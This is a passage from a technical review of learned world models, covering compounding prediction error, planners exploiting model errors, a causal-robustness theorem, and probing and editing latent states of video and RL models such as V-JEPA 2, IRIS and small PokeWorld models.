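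Asadi and colleagues prove the bound twice, once with the true system's L and once with the learned model's. The second version, which *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) uses, needs ε to hold only along the path that the real system takes. That path resembles the training data only if the actions do. L must also describe how the learned model stretches the gap between real and predicted states, and ordinary one-step training does not control that away from the data. *Beyond a single latent space* therefore treats its constants as conditions on the rollouts considered, not as measured properties of the model.

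Drift can also have a consistent direction, which makes errors add up instead of cancelling. In the video generator that *LongForcing* examined, the average values of the latent channels shifted the same way across 20 videos once rollouts ran past the training length.

One remedy is to stop feeding predictions back into the model. In *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, Song, Wang and Li (2026) modified TD-MPC2 so that its latent dynamics model takes a whole sequence of actions and outputs all the resulting latent states at once. Their agent had the best average performance of the methods they compared on simulated humanoid tasks. *Beyond Myopic World Models* points out that predicting the fiftieth state directly from the first can be much harder to learn than predicting a single step. For the upright pole, the fiftieth state is also extremely sensitive to the first, so a small error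 in the starting state still ruins the prediction.

### What the planner adds

A planner keeps the rollouts that the model scores best. Some of these are good plans, but others score well only because the model's predictions are wrong. Suppose 300 plans are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The scores are unbiased across all the plans, but the plan with the best score, which the agent carries out, will on average look about 2.9σ better than it is.

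If the model's estimate for each plan is off by at most E, the chosen plan is at most 2E worse than the best one, because the model may overrate the chosen plan by E and underrate the best plan by E. Song and Cai's bound on planning losses has the same factor of two. However, E must cover every plan the search evaluates, including plans with harder pushes than any in the training data.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in planners that adjust actions by following the gradient of the predicted cost. In PointMaze, a simulated navigation task, the predicted distance to the goal fell steadily while the real distance did not. With the cross-entropy method (CEM), a common planner that samples actions instead of following gradients, there was almost no gap between the two distances.

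CEM is vulnerable on other tasks. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran CEM's current plan in the simulator after every round of search. They used DINO-WM, a latent world model built on a frozen image encoder, and a task in which an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept improving. At round 30, CEM's plans failed on 52% of the problems it had solved in an earlier round.

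Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. CEM lost none on PointMaze, which fits what Agrawal and colleagues found there and suggests that PointMaze was an easy test.

Early in the search, candidates differ a lot in real quality, so picking the lowest predicted cost mostly picks better plans. The decline comes later because, once the poor candidates are gone, the remaining differences in predicted cost are largely model error. In the two-room task, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs at round 10, but only 44% at round 20.

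Tian and colleagues traced many of the failures in this task to faulty data, in which the agent moved twice as far in the images as in the recorded positions. The model's validation loss looked normal, but the error led the planner to choose actions that were too large. Training further on corrected positions cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 5%. Limiting actions to the range in the training data helped less, lowering the share to 37%. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the same limit did not change the share of lost problems, because most failing plans combined ordinary actions in ways the model mispredicted.

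These figures are for a single search without replanning. When Tian and colleagues stopped each search after 10 rounds and let the agent replan once, CEM solved 88% of the two-room problems. Replanning therefore makes up for much of the weakness, and a benchmark that reports only the final success rate will not reveal it.

### What robustness to shifts requires

Drift and planning both take a model away from its training data. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that can handle a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment.

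They describe the environment as a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects, with a probability for each variable given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a utility. A shift is a change imposed on a variable from outside, such as fixing its value or adding a constant to it, without regard to the other variables. The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't retrain. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. The theorem requires that, for every such shift σ and every random mixture of them,

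E[U | agent's policy, σ] ≥ E[U | best policy, σ] − δ.

If δ is zero, the agent's decisions are enough to recover the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that directly or indirectly affects the utility, including variables the agent never observes. If δ is small, the recovered model is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

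*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the intuition. To respond well to shifts, an agent must know how the direct causes of its utility work. Those causes can shift too, so it must also know what affects them, and so on back through the causal graph. The proof finds the mixture of shifts at which the agent's decision changes, much as the later theorem by Richens and colleagues uses bets to find a probability.

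Suppose a model has learned only by watching footage of dry tables and wet ones. The wet tables look darker and produce less drag, so the model can predict drag from darkness and be right every time on that footage. Dimming the lamp also makes a table look darker but doesn't change its drag, so a model that relies on darkness would predict too little drag. The footage alone may not show whether darkness, water or something else causes the low drag.

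Richens and Everitt's theorem turns this into a limit on every learning method. If a method could guarantee low regret after all these shifts from observational data alone, one could work out the causal structure from its decisions, so the data must already have determined that structure. Observational data in general do not, and more footage of the same kind or a larger network would not change that. The learner needs either additional assumptions or data from interventions. A robot's own actions count as interventions if they vary enough, but only on the things it acts on. For example, a robot that only pushes pucks does not intervene on whether the table is wet.

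The theorem covers decisions such as diagnosing a patient, but not decisions that affect the utility by changing the environment, such as pushing a puck. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment. The original theorem also holds only for "almost all" environments. One exception is an environment with a variable that alters only the spread of the utility and not its average. Such a variable never changes the best decision, so it can't be inferred from the agent's decisions.

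The requirement of low regret under interventions on every variable is harder to avoid, and it seems unlikely that any existing robot meets it. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still learn part of the causal model, but their theorem does not determine which part. An agent that copes with new lamps and colours may therefore have learned nothing about drag.

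## Probing and editing the latent states of trained models

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict moves in the board game Othello. The model never received a picture of the board, but probes could recover the position of the pieces from its activations, the numbers its layers compute. Neel Nanda and colleagues then showed that linear probes were enough. *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model* (2025) describes the Othello work as evidence that linear world representations can form without explicit supervision.

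Researchers have since applied the same method to world models and video models that others had trained. Some also edit the activations to see whether the predictions change. A change could show that the model uses the information the probe found.

### The ball and the paddle

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed IRIS and DIAMOND on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. For each game, Zhang collected 10,000 frames, took the true positions from the console's memory, and trained a linear probe and a small nonlinear one on every layer. In Breakout, the best linear probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 from IRIS and 0.81 from DIAMOND, but its vertical position with only 0.58 and 0.57. R² was above 0.999 for the paddle's position and the points total. In Pong, which has no bricks and fewer objects, R² for the ball's position reached 0.97 and 0.98.

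A linear probe on raw pixels scored −1.31 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, far worse than guessing the average. But it scored 0.9989 for the paddle and 0.9998 for the points total, so the models' near-perfect scores for those two are not evidence of what either model has learned.

Even the ball's position can mostly be recovered before IRIS's dynamics model runs. IRIS first turns each frame into 16 tokens and then predicts later tokens with a transformer. A probe on the first stage alone scores 0.83, and the transformer adds 0.02. Zhang suggests that the first stage encodes where things are and the transformer models how they change. That may be right, but the probes tested only for quantities visible in a single frame, and not, for example, for the ball's velocity, which the transformer would need.

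In DIAMOND, the linear probe's score depends heavily on the layer. It is 0.81 at the narrow middle of the network and −0.27 in a later stage, where a nonlinear probe still reaches 0.91.

Zhang then edited IRIS's activations at layer 5 by adding multiples of the probe's direction, and measured how much the predicted next-token probabilities changed using the KL divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. Larger edits changed the predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97 between edit size and KL divergence for both the ball's position and the paddle's. Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions.

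This is weak evidence, because a bigger push in almost any direction will change a network's predictions more. For small pushes, the KL divergence grows with the square of their size, and evenly spaced numbers starting from zero have a correlation of about 0.97 with their own squares. A random direction could therefore produce a similar figure, but Zhang doesn't report one for comparison. The KL divergence also doesn't show whether the predicted ball moved the right way. IRIS can turn its tokens back into a picture, so one could shift the ball's position to the right and check whether the ball appears further right in the next frame.

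At α = 40, editing the paddle's position changed the predictions about 16 times as much as editing the ball's. In a separate test, Zhang replaced each of the 16 tokens in turn. Replacing the token that covered the score and part of the bricks had the largest effect, changing about half of the predicted tokens.

### Motion inside a video encoder

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, probed three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and the largest VideoMAE-v2, which learns by filling in missing pixels. Both models split a video into small patches and pass them through a stack of layers. The probes read the encoders, not V-JEPA 2's predictor, so the results mostly concern what the models extract from input video and only indirectly what they predict.

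The first task came from IntPhys, a benchmark of paired videos, one of which breaks a physical rule. For example, an object vanishes or a cube turns into a cone. In the early layers of V-JEPA 2, linear probes distinguished possible videos from impossible ones with about 50% accuracy, which is chance. About a third of the way through the network, accuracy jumped to between 85% and 95%. This happened at the same relative depth in all three model sizes, and Joseph and colleagues call the transition the Physics Emergence Zone. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then fell towards the output, so an engineer who probed only the final layer would underestimate what the network had computed in earlier layers.

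To find out what changes at that depth, the researchers rendered 392 short videos of a ball moving in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds. Speed was readable from the earliest layers, but direction became reliably readable only at the transition. Before the transition, information about direction was split into fragments tied to particular places in the image. From layer 8 of the 24-layer model onwards, single patches contained enough information to read the direction, and a probe trained on one half of the frame began to work on the other half.

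Acceleration was also readable early. Joseph and colleagues take this to mean that the network does not derive acceleration from velocity the way a physics engine would. Their data don't quite support this. Every accelerating ball started from rest under a constant force, so the distance it covered was enough to determine its acceleration.

The jump also appeared in detecting videos with shuffled frames, but not in counting objects, classifying images or recognising actions, so it does not seem to be a general effect of depth.

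Direction and plausibility become readable at the same depth, and a model that worked like a physics engine might use direction to compute plausibility. To test this, Joseph and colleagues measured the overlap between the subspaces of the activation space that the two sets of probes read from. In a space of d dimensions, a random subspace of k dimensions captures a share k/d of another random subspace on average. For the subspaces here, chance overlap would be 6% to 13%, and the measured overlap was 7% to 13%. They conclude that the model does not reuse direction when it computes plausibility. But the direction probes were trained on the ball videos and the plausibility probes on IntPhys. If the activations hold several versions of the same information, two probes trained on different videos could easily read different versions.

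The researchers got better evidence from ablations. They blocked attention, the mechanism by which one patch uses information from others, only between nearby patches and only in the transition layers.

| Attention blocked | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible | Image classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 7 patches in space | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 3 steps in time | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
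| Within 3 patches and 1 step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Image classification barely gets worse, so the damage is fairly specific to motion. Joseph and colleagues emphasise that both physical tasks depend on the same local processing. However, the blocks affect the two tasks differently. Blocking short-range attention in time leaves direction mostly readable but reduces plausibility judgements almost to chance. The combined block makes direction nearly unreadable, yet plausibility judgements stay above chance. This would be hard to explain if those judgements depended mainly on the direction that these probes read.

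### Why a distributed code resists inspection

Joseph and colleagues also measured how many dimensions the network uses for direction. They trained a probe, removed the part of the activations it used, trained a new probe on the remainder, and repeated this until the probes failed. At the transition, probes could still recover direction for roughly 40 to 50 rounds and plausibility for about 20. Near the output, they could recover direction for up to 80 rounds.

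When a latent state stores a quantity in more than one form, a probe can read it easily, but editing the value the probe reads may not change the model's prediction. Suppose a latent state stores a puck's velocity twice, as v and as v³. A puck moving at 1 metre per second gives (1, 1), and one moving at 2 gives (2, 8). A linear probe learns to read the first number. To see what the model would predict for a faster puck, an inspector changes that number from 1 to 2. The resulting state, (2, 1), matches no real puck. The probe now reads 2, but latent dynamics that rely on the second number will still predict a puck moving at 1.

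If the inspector deleted only the first number, the predictions would stay the same, and the inspector might wrongly conclude that the model does not use velocity. An inspector can read a quantity from one good copy, but has to change every copy consistently to edit it reliably. With dozens of dimensions involved, the inspector can't be sure of having found every copy.

The editing test by Joseph and colleagues is consistent with this. They tried to edit the latent states so that a probe would read the ball's direction as 90 degrees in every video, then checked the result with a separate probe trained on different videos. Without editing, the second probe's readings were 82.9 degrees from the target on average. Edits based on one to five probes left the error above 50 degrees, while edits based on 20 cut it to 11.9. In language models, by contrast, a single direction in activation space can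 control behaviour as complex as refusing a request. Joseph and colleagues' test shows that the edit carries over to a new probe, but it does not show that V-JEPA 2 would predict a different path for the ball. Tan and colleagues test predictions of that kind in PokeWorld.

In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) reports much easier control over plausibility. A concept activation vector is the weight vector of a linear probe, scaled to length one. Alam trained a probe on IntPhys at layer 5 of VideoMAE-base, a 12-layer encoder, and added a multiple of its vector to the activations. With a multiple of +5, the probability that a test video was impossible went to 1, and with −5 it went to 0.

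This result was nearly guaranteed, because the same probe supplied the vector and measured the effect. The probe's score for activations f is w·f + b. Adding α·w/‖w‖ changes it to

w·f + b + α‖w‖,

so the score rises by α‖w‖ for every video, whatever the network has learned. A probe trained on scrambled labels would respond in the same way. Alam also found that edits at layers 6 to 11 had no effect and took this as evidence that the relevant representation is at layer 5 or earlier. But the measurement was at layer 5, and information in this network flows only forwards, so later edits could not have changed it.

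The two studies also differ on how many dimensions encode plausibility. Alam's probes fell to near chance after two or three rounds of removal, compared with about 20 for Joseph and colleagues. Alam's model is smaller, and its best probe started at only 70.1% accuracy, which leaves less to remove. Alam also found no sharp transition between layers, since the first layer already scored 69.8%.

### Looking for better units

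If single coordinates mix many things, it may help to re-express the activations as features that are easier to name. A sparse autoencoder does this by learning a large dictionary of features and reconstructing each activation vector from a few of them. Tjitrahardja (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations*, trained one on V-JEPA 2's activations for first-person videos of people handling objects. It expands the 1,024 numbers for each patch into 16,384 features, of which at most 32 are active at once.

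Linear classifiers were then trained to detect whether an object changed state in a clip. Given one clip with a change and one without, the classifier using sparse features scored the clip with the change higher 75.1% of the time, against 70.2% for the classifier using the original activations. The difference may not mean much, because the results come from a single split of the data and the two classifiers used different training procedures. Still, the result suggests that the sparse features keep information relevant to the task, even though the autoencoder reconstructs only 71% of the activations' variance.

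Naming the features was harder. Tjitrahardja watched five clips for each of the ten features whose activity rose most around the moment of change, then tentatively described five of them and found the other five ambiguous. The clearest was active when a hand shifted its grip on an object or repositioned it.

Liu used a much smaller vocabulary, sorting V-JEPA 2's latent vectors into eight symbols without any labels. Pairs of action categories chosen to differ in grip, object shape or timing gave significantly different mixtures of symbols. But the symbols carried only 0.04 to 0.12 bits about the category, out of the 3 bits that eight symbols can carry. This is enough for a statistical test over many clips but far too little to monitor a single rollout.

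Researchers can also edit a model by holding a sparse feature fixed. In *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, orikabeli describes this as one of three ways to edit a JEPA encoder, along with adding a direction, as Alam did, and splicing in activations from another frame. Tjitrahardja did not edit the sparse features, so it remains unclear whether V-JEPA 2 uses the feature for a hand's grip.

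### Running a video generator backwards

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, found signs of physical structure in video generators, which learn only to remove noise. A generator of this kind works on videos that an autoencoder has compressed. It starts from random noise Z₀ at t = 0 and follows a learned velocity field v until it reaches a clean compressed video Z₁ at t = 1:

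dZ/dt = v(Z, t).

To train a plausibility probe, one needs activations for videos already known to be possible or impossible, but a generator produces its own videos. Esmati and colleagues got around this by running the process in reverse. They compress a real video and step back towards noise,

Z(t − Δt) = Z(t) − Δt · v(Z(t), t),

recording the activations along the way. Each step is slightly wrong because it uses the velocity at the later point instead of the earlier one, but the error shrinks as the steps get smaller.

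Halfway along this path, linear probes on the generator WAN-1.3B correctly classified 81.27% of videos as plausible or implausible, averaged over the IntPhys and InfLevel benchmarks. V-JEPA 2 ViT-L, the smallest version that Joseph and colleagues probed, reached 71.36%. Probes on the autoencoder's compressed videos scored 50%, which is chance, so the signal becomes linearly readable only inside the generator.

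The comparison with V-JEPA 2 is not clear-cut, because both figures are averages over all layers, which lowers the score of a model whose first third of layers carries almost no signal. WAN's best layer reached 88.9%, within the range that Joseph and colleagues reported for V-JEPA 2 after its transition, though the two studies used different protocols. On IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark with realistic scenes and moving cameras, all the models scored between about 55% and 68%, and the generators had no overall advantage.

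The signal contains quantitative information as well as a yes-or-no judgement. For a thrown ball, probes recovered the starting position with an R² of at least 0.99 from all three generators tested. For the initial velocity, R² was 0.88 in WAN and about 0.99 in the other two.

WAN's probe accuracy fell from 82% to 57% with 20 reverse steps instead of 100, although the video reconstructed from the resulting noise still looked right. Esmati and colleagues infer that the signal depends on following the generator's own path closely. A faithful-looking reconstruction is therefore not a sufficient check when probing a generator.

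They also added noise to one layer at a time during generation and used their probes to judge how plausible the resulting videos were. Plausibility was easiest to read from the later middle layers, around layer 22 of 30 in WAN, but adding noise to layers 3 to 5 did the most damage. This may be partly because noise added to an early layer passes through more of the network. Still, the layer where a probe works best is not necessarily the best place to intervene.

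*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) is less favourable to generators. It compares LTX-Video, a newer version of one of the generators above, with five encoders from the V-JEPA and VideoMAE families. The tests are IntPhys 2 and a set of minimal video pairs, in which two similar videos need opposite answers. A model scores on a pair only if it gets both videos right, so guessing gives 25%. On IntPhys 2, a model must rank two possible clips above two impossible ones, which a random ranking does one time in six.

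With linear probes, LTX-Video came first of the six models on the pairs and second on IntPhys 2. With attentive probes, which are small transformers that can compare patches across time, it came last on both. It scored 83.0% on the pairs, while the encoders scored 89.9% to 95.0%. A ranking of models by how much physics they encode may therefore depend mostly on the choice of probe.

As a control, Punzo and colleagues retrained the attentive probe with randomised labels. Scores on the pairs dropped to between 9% and 17%, which rules out that the probe was merely memorising the benchmark's structure. Shuffling the frames lowered most scores, but on IntPhys 2 the attentive probe on V-JEPA 2.1 scored 60.8% whether the frames were in order or shuffled, so what it detects doesn't depend on the order of events.

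### Untrained networks can pass too

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a successful linear probe does not show that a network has learned something, because a probe would also succeed on a wide enough network with random weights. All the studies above treat a successful probe as a sign of learning.

Each unit in an untrained network with random weights computes an arbitrary nonlinear function of the scene. One might respond to fast pucks near the left edge, another to slow pucks in two of the corners. With enough different units, a linear probe can approximate almost any smooth function of the scene as a weighted sum of their outputs, including the puck's velocity, even though no unit represents velocity.

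Kutluozen and colleagues passed two hidden variables through a fixed random transformation and then a small network. When the network was about 100 units wide, probes recovered both variables almost perfectly from the untrained version as well as a trained one.

To tell the two apart, the researchers turn the probe around. An ordinary probe predicts the true quantities z(x) from the activations f(x). Reverse prediction fits the activations as a linear function of the true quantities and asks how much of their variance this explains:

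R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − W z(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖².

Here W and μ are the best-fitting weights and offset, and E is the average over inputs. The score is near 1 when the activations are mainly linear combinations of the true quantities, and low when most of their variation is something else, even if the quantities are readable. In the simulation, the untrained network scored about 0.2. A trained network scored 0.78 or 0.99, depending on whether training penalised large weights, although ordinary probes gave it a perfect score in both cases.

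A network may need most of its variance for other things, so the raw score, R²_rev, has a ceiling. With r independent true quantities, it can't exceed the share of variance in the r directions where the activations vary most. Suppose a latent state has four independent coordinates: the puck's position and velocity, each with variance 1, and two for the table's pattern, each with variance 9. An ordinary probe recovers position and velocity perfectly. Reverse prediction gives the puck a score of 2/20, or 10%, which is a ninth of the ceiling of 18/20, or 90%.

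This example also shows a limit of the test. The latent state represents the puck cleanly, in two separate coordinates, and the puck scores poorly only because the table's pattern varies more. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that a low score doesn't exclude other kinds of structure, and that a quantity encoded faithfully along a curve would also score low. Reverse prediction measures how prominent a quantity is, not how accurately the network represents it or whether the network uses it.

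They applied the test to DINOv3, a widely used image encoder, with drawn scenes of four people and two animals. Ordinary linear probes recovered the figures' positions from the activations with an average R² of 0.88. Reverse prediction, from positions to activations, reached only 0.18, compared with 0.02 for an untrained copy. They also computed the ceiling for one of the two drawing styles, where the trained network reached 35% of it and the untrained one 5%. Training had clearly made the positions more prominent, but most of the variation in the activations was still not a linear function of them.

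Five other transformer encoders also beat their untrained copies on these scenes. Within the DINOv3 family, larger models scored higher with ordinary probes but lower with reverse prediction, so a probe score can rise while the quantity accounts for less of the representation. Results on simpler benchmarks were mixed. On two of them, trained encoders scored higher than untrained ones with ordinary probes but lower with reverse prediction, partly because the untrained networks' activations varied along only a few directions.

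The researchers also trained probes on one drawing style and tested them on the other. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained copy. The trained encoder kept its advantage, but the raw predictions were badly scaled, with an R² as low as −58.8, so an engineer would have had to recalibrate such a probe before using it in the new style.

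### Which findings hold up

Kutluozen and colleagues tested image encoders, not world models, so they haven't refuted any of the earlier studies. But their argument does show that probing studies need to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network as a control. Scrambled labels can't replace this control because random features carry real information about the input. An untrained network could therefore succeed with true labels and fail with scrambled ones, just as a trained network does.

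Zhang included an untrained model, which scored −1.21 for the ball's horizontal position, far below the trained models. But it also scored −1.14 for the paddle, which a probe can read almost perfectly from raw pixels, so the setup may have been unfair to the untrained model. Zhang's linear probes used a fixed penalty on large weights, and Kutluozen and colleagues found that this kind of penalty can hide what random features contain. When they tuned it, the untrained DINOv3's R² rose from 0.33 to 0.66. Training probably makes the ball's position easier to read, but by less than the gap between Zhang's scores.

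Joseph and colleagues don't report probing an untrained network as a control, but the jump in probe performance a third of the way through V-JEPA 2 probably comes from training. All the layers have the same width, so width can't explain why probes succeed at layer 8 after failing at layer 7, or why this happens for motion and not for counting objects. Their finding that direction takes up dozens of dimensions is weaker evidence of learning. A large collection of random curves would also contain many separate ways to read direction, so a high count need not mean that training built an elaborate code for motion. The responses of individual units are better evidence of learned organisation. At layer 8, each unit responds most strongly to one direction of motion, and together their preferred directions cover the full circle, an order absent from the first layer.

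Esmati and colleagues don't report an untrained control either. The chance result on the autoencoder's output shows that the generator adds something, but an untrained transformer would also add nonlinear functions of its input, which could explain the result. The drop from 82% to 57% with fewer reverse steps counts against this explanation, because the network and its width stayed the same.

WorldModelLens, an open-source toolkit, may make such controls easier to run. It gives Dreamer, TD-MPC2, IRIS, the image model I-JEPA and several others a common interface, so probing, sparse autoencoders and activation patching (copying activations from one run into another) each need only one implementation. In principle, a researcher who wrote an untrained-network control for IRIS could also run it on TD-MPC2.

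## What makes a quantity readable, and whether the model uses it

Finished models usually differ in data, size, sensors and training objective at once, so probing them rarely explains why a quantity is readable in one and not in another. Tan and colleagues therefore trained small models in PokeWorld, changing one design choice at a time. They probed each model and measured how its predictions changed when the physics changed.

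### Hidden physics in PokeWorld

In each PokeWorld episode, the disc that the finger pushes looks the same but has a different mass m, drag γ and contact stiffness k, which is how hard it pushes back when the finger presses into it. Away from the arena's walls, its velocity v follows

m · dv/dt = F − γmv,  with  F = k · d^(3/2),

where d is how deeply the finger overlaps the disc. Drag sets how quickly a gliding disc slows, whatever its mass. Mass sets how much speed a given push produces. Stiffness sets the height and duration of the force peak when the finger hits the disc, but has little effect on where the disc goes.

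A low probe score can mean that the model lost the information or that its sensors never supplied it. To tell these cases apart, Tan and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to estimate each property from 16 time steps of raw sensor data (camera frames, the finger's position and velocity, and touch), using the true values as labels. They call the network's R² on new episodes the recovery reference. On stretches that included contact, it was 0.71 for mass, 0.41 for drag and 0.78 for stiffness. Drag was hard to estimate there because a disc that the finger keeps hitting rarely glides. On pure glides, the reference for drag was 0.99.

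### Prediction targets decide what stays readable

The world models are JEPAs with about five million parameters and the same Gaussian regulariser as LeWorldModel. Some receive touch and the finger's state as inputs in addition to camera frames, and some are trained to predict touch and the finger's state in addition to future latent states. The table gives R² for linear probes on stretches with contact, averaged over three training runs.

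| Inputs | Predicted besides latent states | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | Nothing | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Frames, finger state, touch | Nothing | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Frames | Finger state | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Frames | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Frames | Finger state, touch | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Frames, finger state, touch | Finger state, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

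The model in the second row receives the full touch signal, from which the recurrent network recovers stiffness well, but a linear probe cannot recover stiffness from the model's latent state. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the loss. With a squared error, the best prediction is the average of the possible outcomes given the inputs, so encoding a quantity lowers the loss only if the quantity changes that average. Stiffness changes future touch readings but has little effect on future images.

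Varying the weight of contact frames in the touch loss also supports this explanation. The loss normally gives frames with contact four times the weight of other frames. When Tan and colleagues cut that weight to 1, 0.25 and 0, the probe's R² for stiffness fell from 0.49 to 0.31, 0.10 and 0.00. The scores for mass and drag changed much less. Replacing latent prediction with pixel reconstruction did not make stiffness readable in a model trained only on frames, so adding a decoder does not help with a quantity that barely affects the image.

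The fourth row shows that a world model can exceed the recovery reference. The recurrent network could not recover stiffness from frames alone (R² of −0.03), yet a world model that received only frames and predicted touch reached 0.43. One likely reason is that the recurrent network received only the disc's trajectory, extracted from the frames, while the world model received whole images that also show the finger.

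The second model might still encode stiffness in a form that a linear probe misses. Tan and colleagues tried nonlinear probes, which didn't detect it either. But these probes also scored 0.00 for mass in that model, where the linear probe scored 0.21. A well-trained nonlinear probe should do at least as well as a linear one, so the nonlinear results are weak evidence that the stiffness information is gone.

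Real robot data show a similar pattern. RH20T is a collection of robot manipulation recordings with camera images, the arm's pose and the force at its wrist. Tan and colleagues trained models on one robot's recordings and tested them on tasks left out of training. When a model received force and also had to predict it, a probe could read the current force with an R² of 0.88. When a model received force but predicted only latent states, the R² was −0.16. The same network had an R² of 0.91 before any training, because random weights leave the force reading almost intact. Training without force as a target therefore made force less readable.

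In PokeWorld, predicting touch was enough to make stiffness readable even when the model didn't receive touch. But on the robot, a model that predicted force without receiving it scored −0.21. A prediction target cannot supply information that the inputs lack, and a small greyscale image of an arm probably reveals little about the force at its wrist.

### Longer horizons

Predicting further ahead also made the disc's position and velocity more readable. With a strong regulariser, a frames-only model that predicted one step ahead gave an R² of 0.05 for position and 0.11 for velocity. When the model also had to predict 4 and 16 steps ahead, these rose to 0.90 and 0.35.

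The sliding puck shows why velocity matters more when a model predicts further ahead. With the drag and frame rate used earlier, a velocity difference of 0.1 metres per second changes the puck's position by about 1 centimetre in the next frame and by 11 centimetres after 16 frames. The resulting squared error is more than a hundred times as large at the longer horizon.

The size of the jump in position depends on the strength of the regulariser. With a regulariser one fifth as strong, one-step prediction already scored 0.85 for position, and longer horizons raised this to 0.99. Tan and colleagues also trained a model with three one-step predictions, which gave prediction the same total weight in the loss as in the long-horizon model. Under the strong regulariser, this model scored 0.34 for position, with large differences between runs. Part of the gain therefore comes from giving prediction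 more weight relative to the regulariser. The gain for velocity is more consistent. With the weaker regulariser, longer horizons raised its score from 0.30 to 0.64.

### Readable but not used, and the reverse

In the model that received and predicted everything, the probe for drag scored only 0.12 on stretches with contact. It scored higher on pure glides, but still well below the recurrent network's 0.99. Even so, the model's predictions depended on drag almost exactly as they should. Its predicted glide distances over 16 steps were somewhat too short overall, but they fell as drag rose with a slope ratio of 1.04, where 1 matches the true physics.

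A latent state could produce this result by storing the distance the disc has left to glide, v/γ. This distance depends on drag and is useful for prediction, but a linear probe can't divide the speed by it to recover γ. Tan and colleagues did not test whether their model stores this distance.

They also produced the opposite case by training a model on extra targets that depend linearly on each hidden property. For drag, the target was the change in log speed over four steps of gliding, which equals −4γΔt. Probes then read drag almost perfectly on glides, but the model predicted longer glides for discs with more drag. An engineer monitoring this model with a drag probe would get accurate readings even though the model's predictions responded to drag in the wrong direction.

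Tan and colleagues also tested how well the models predict the effects of actions. For mass, they ran the simulator twice from the same state, once with a 16-step push and once with no force, and compared the difference in the disc's movement with the model's prediction. The table compares a baseline, the model with extra targets and a model that received the true properties as inputs. All three also received the disc's position and velocity.

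| | Baseline | Extra targets | True properties given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass: probe R² | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Mass: slope ratio for effect of push | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Drag: probe R² | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Drag: slope ratio after release | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Stiffness: probe R² | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Stiffness: slope ratio for peak force | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

The extra targets made mass and drag much more readable, but made the predictions only slightly more responsive to those two quantities. Results for stiffness were better throughout because peak force was itself a prediction target.

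The predicted effect of the push did not become more accurate either. On a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is the error from predicting no effect, the errors were 0.68, 0.72 and 0.65. Always predicting the average effect of a push would have given an error of 0.51. Even the model that received the true mass did worse than this, so a lack of information about mass can't be the main problem.

To find the cause, Tan and colleagues froze the models and trained new output networks on examples of the push test. For the model with extra targets, an output network trained to predict the resulting latent states had an error of 0.34, while one trained to predict the difference in movement had an error of 0.19. Supplying the true properties to the first network only reduced its error to 0.33. Tan and colleagues conclude that the output network's objective limits accuracy more than the content of the latent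 state does.

This conclusion holds for average error but not for the response to mass. An output network trained on the difference in movement also had an error of 0.19 on top of the baseline, where mass was hardly readable. But its slope ratio for mass was 0.06, compared with 0.60 for the network on top of the more readable model. Both networks predict the average push about equally well, but only the second adjusts its prediction for a heavy disc. A readable mass seems to have been necessary for that adjustment but not sufficient.

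### Probe scores and planning success

A good probe score need not mean good planning, because a model may not use the quantities a probe can read. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, tested this by comparing LeWorldModel with three variants trained with extra objectives. They used PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block into a target position. Scores from linear probes for the state, the action and the action needed to reach the goal differed by no more than about 0.03 in R² across the four models. But after one pass through the training data, planning success ranged from 49% for LeWorldModel to 93% for the best variant, DA-LeWM.

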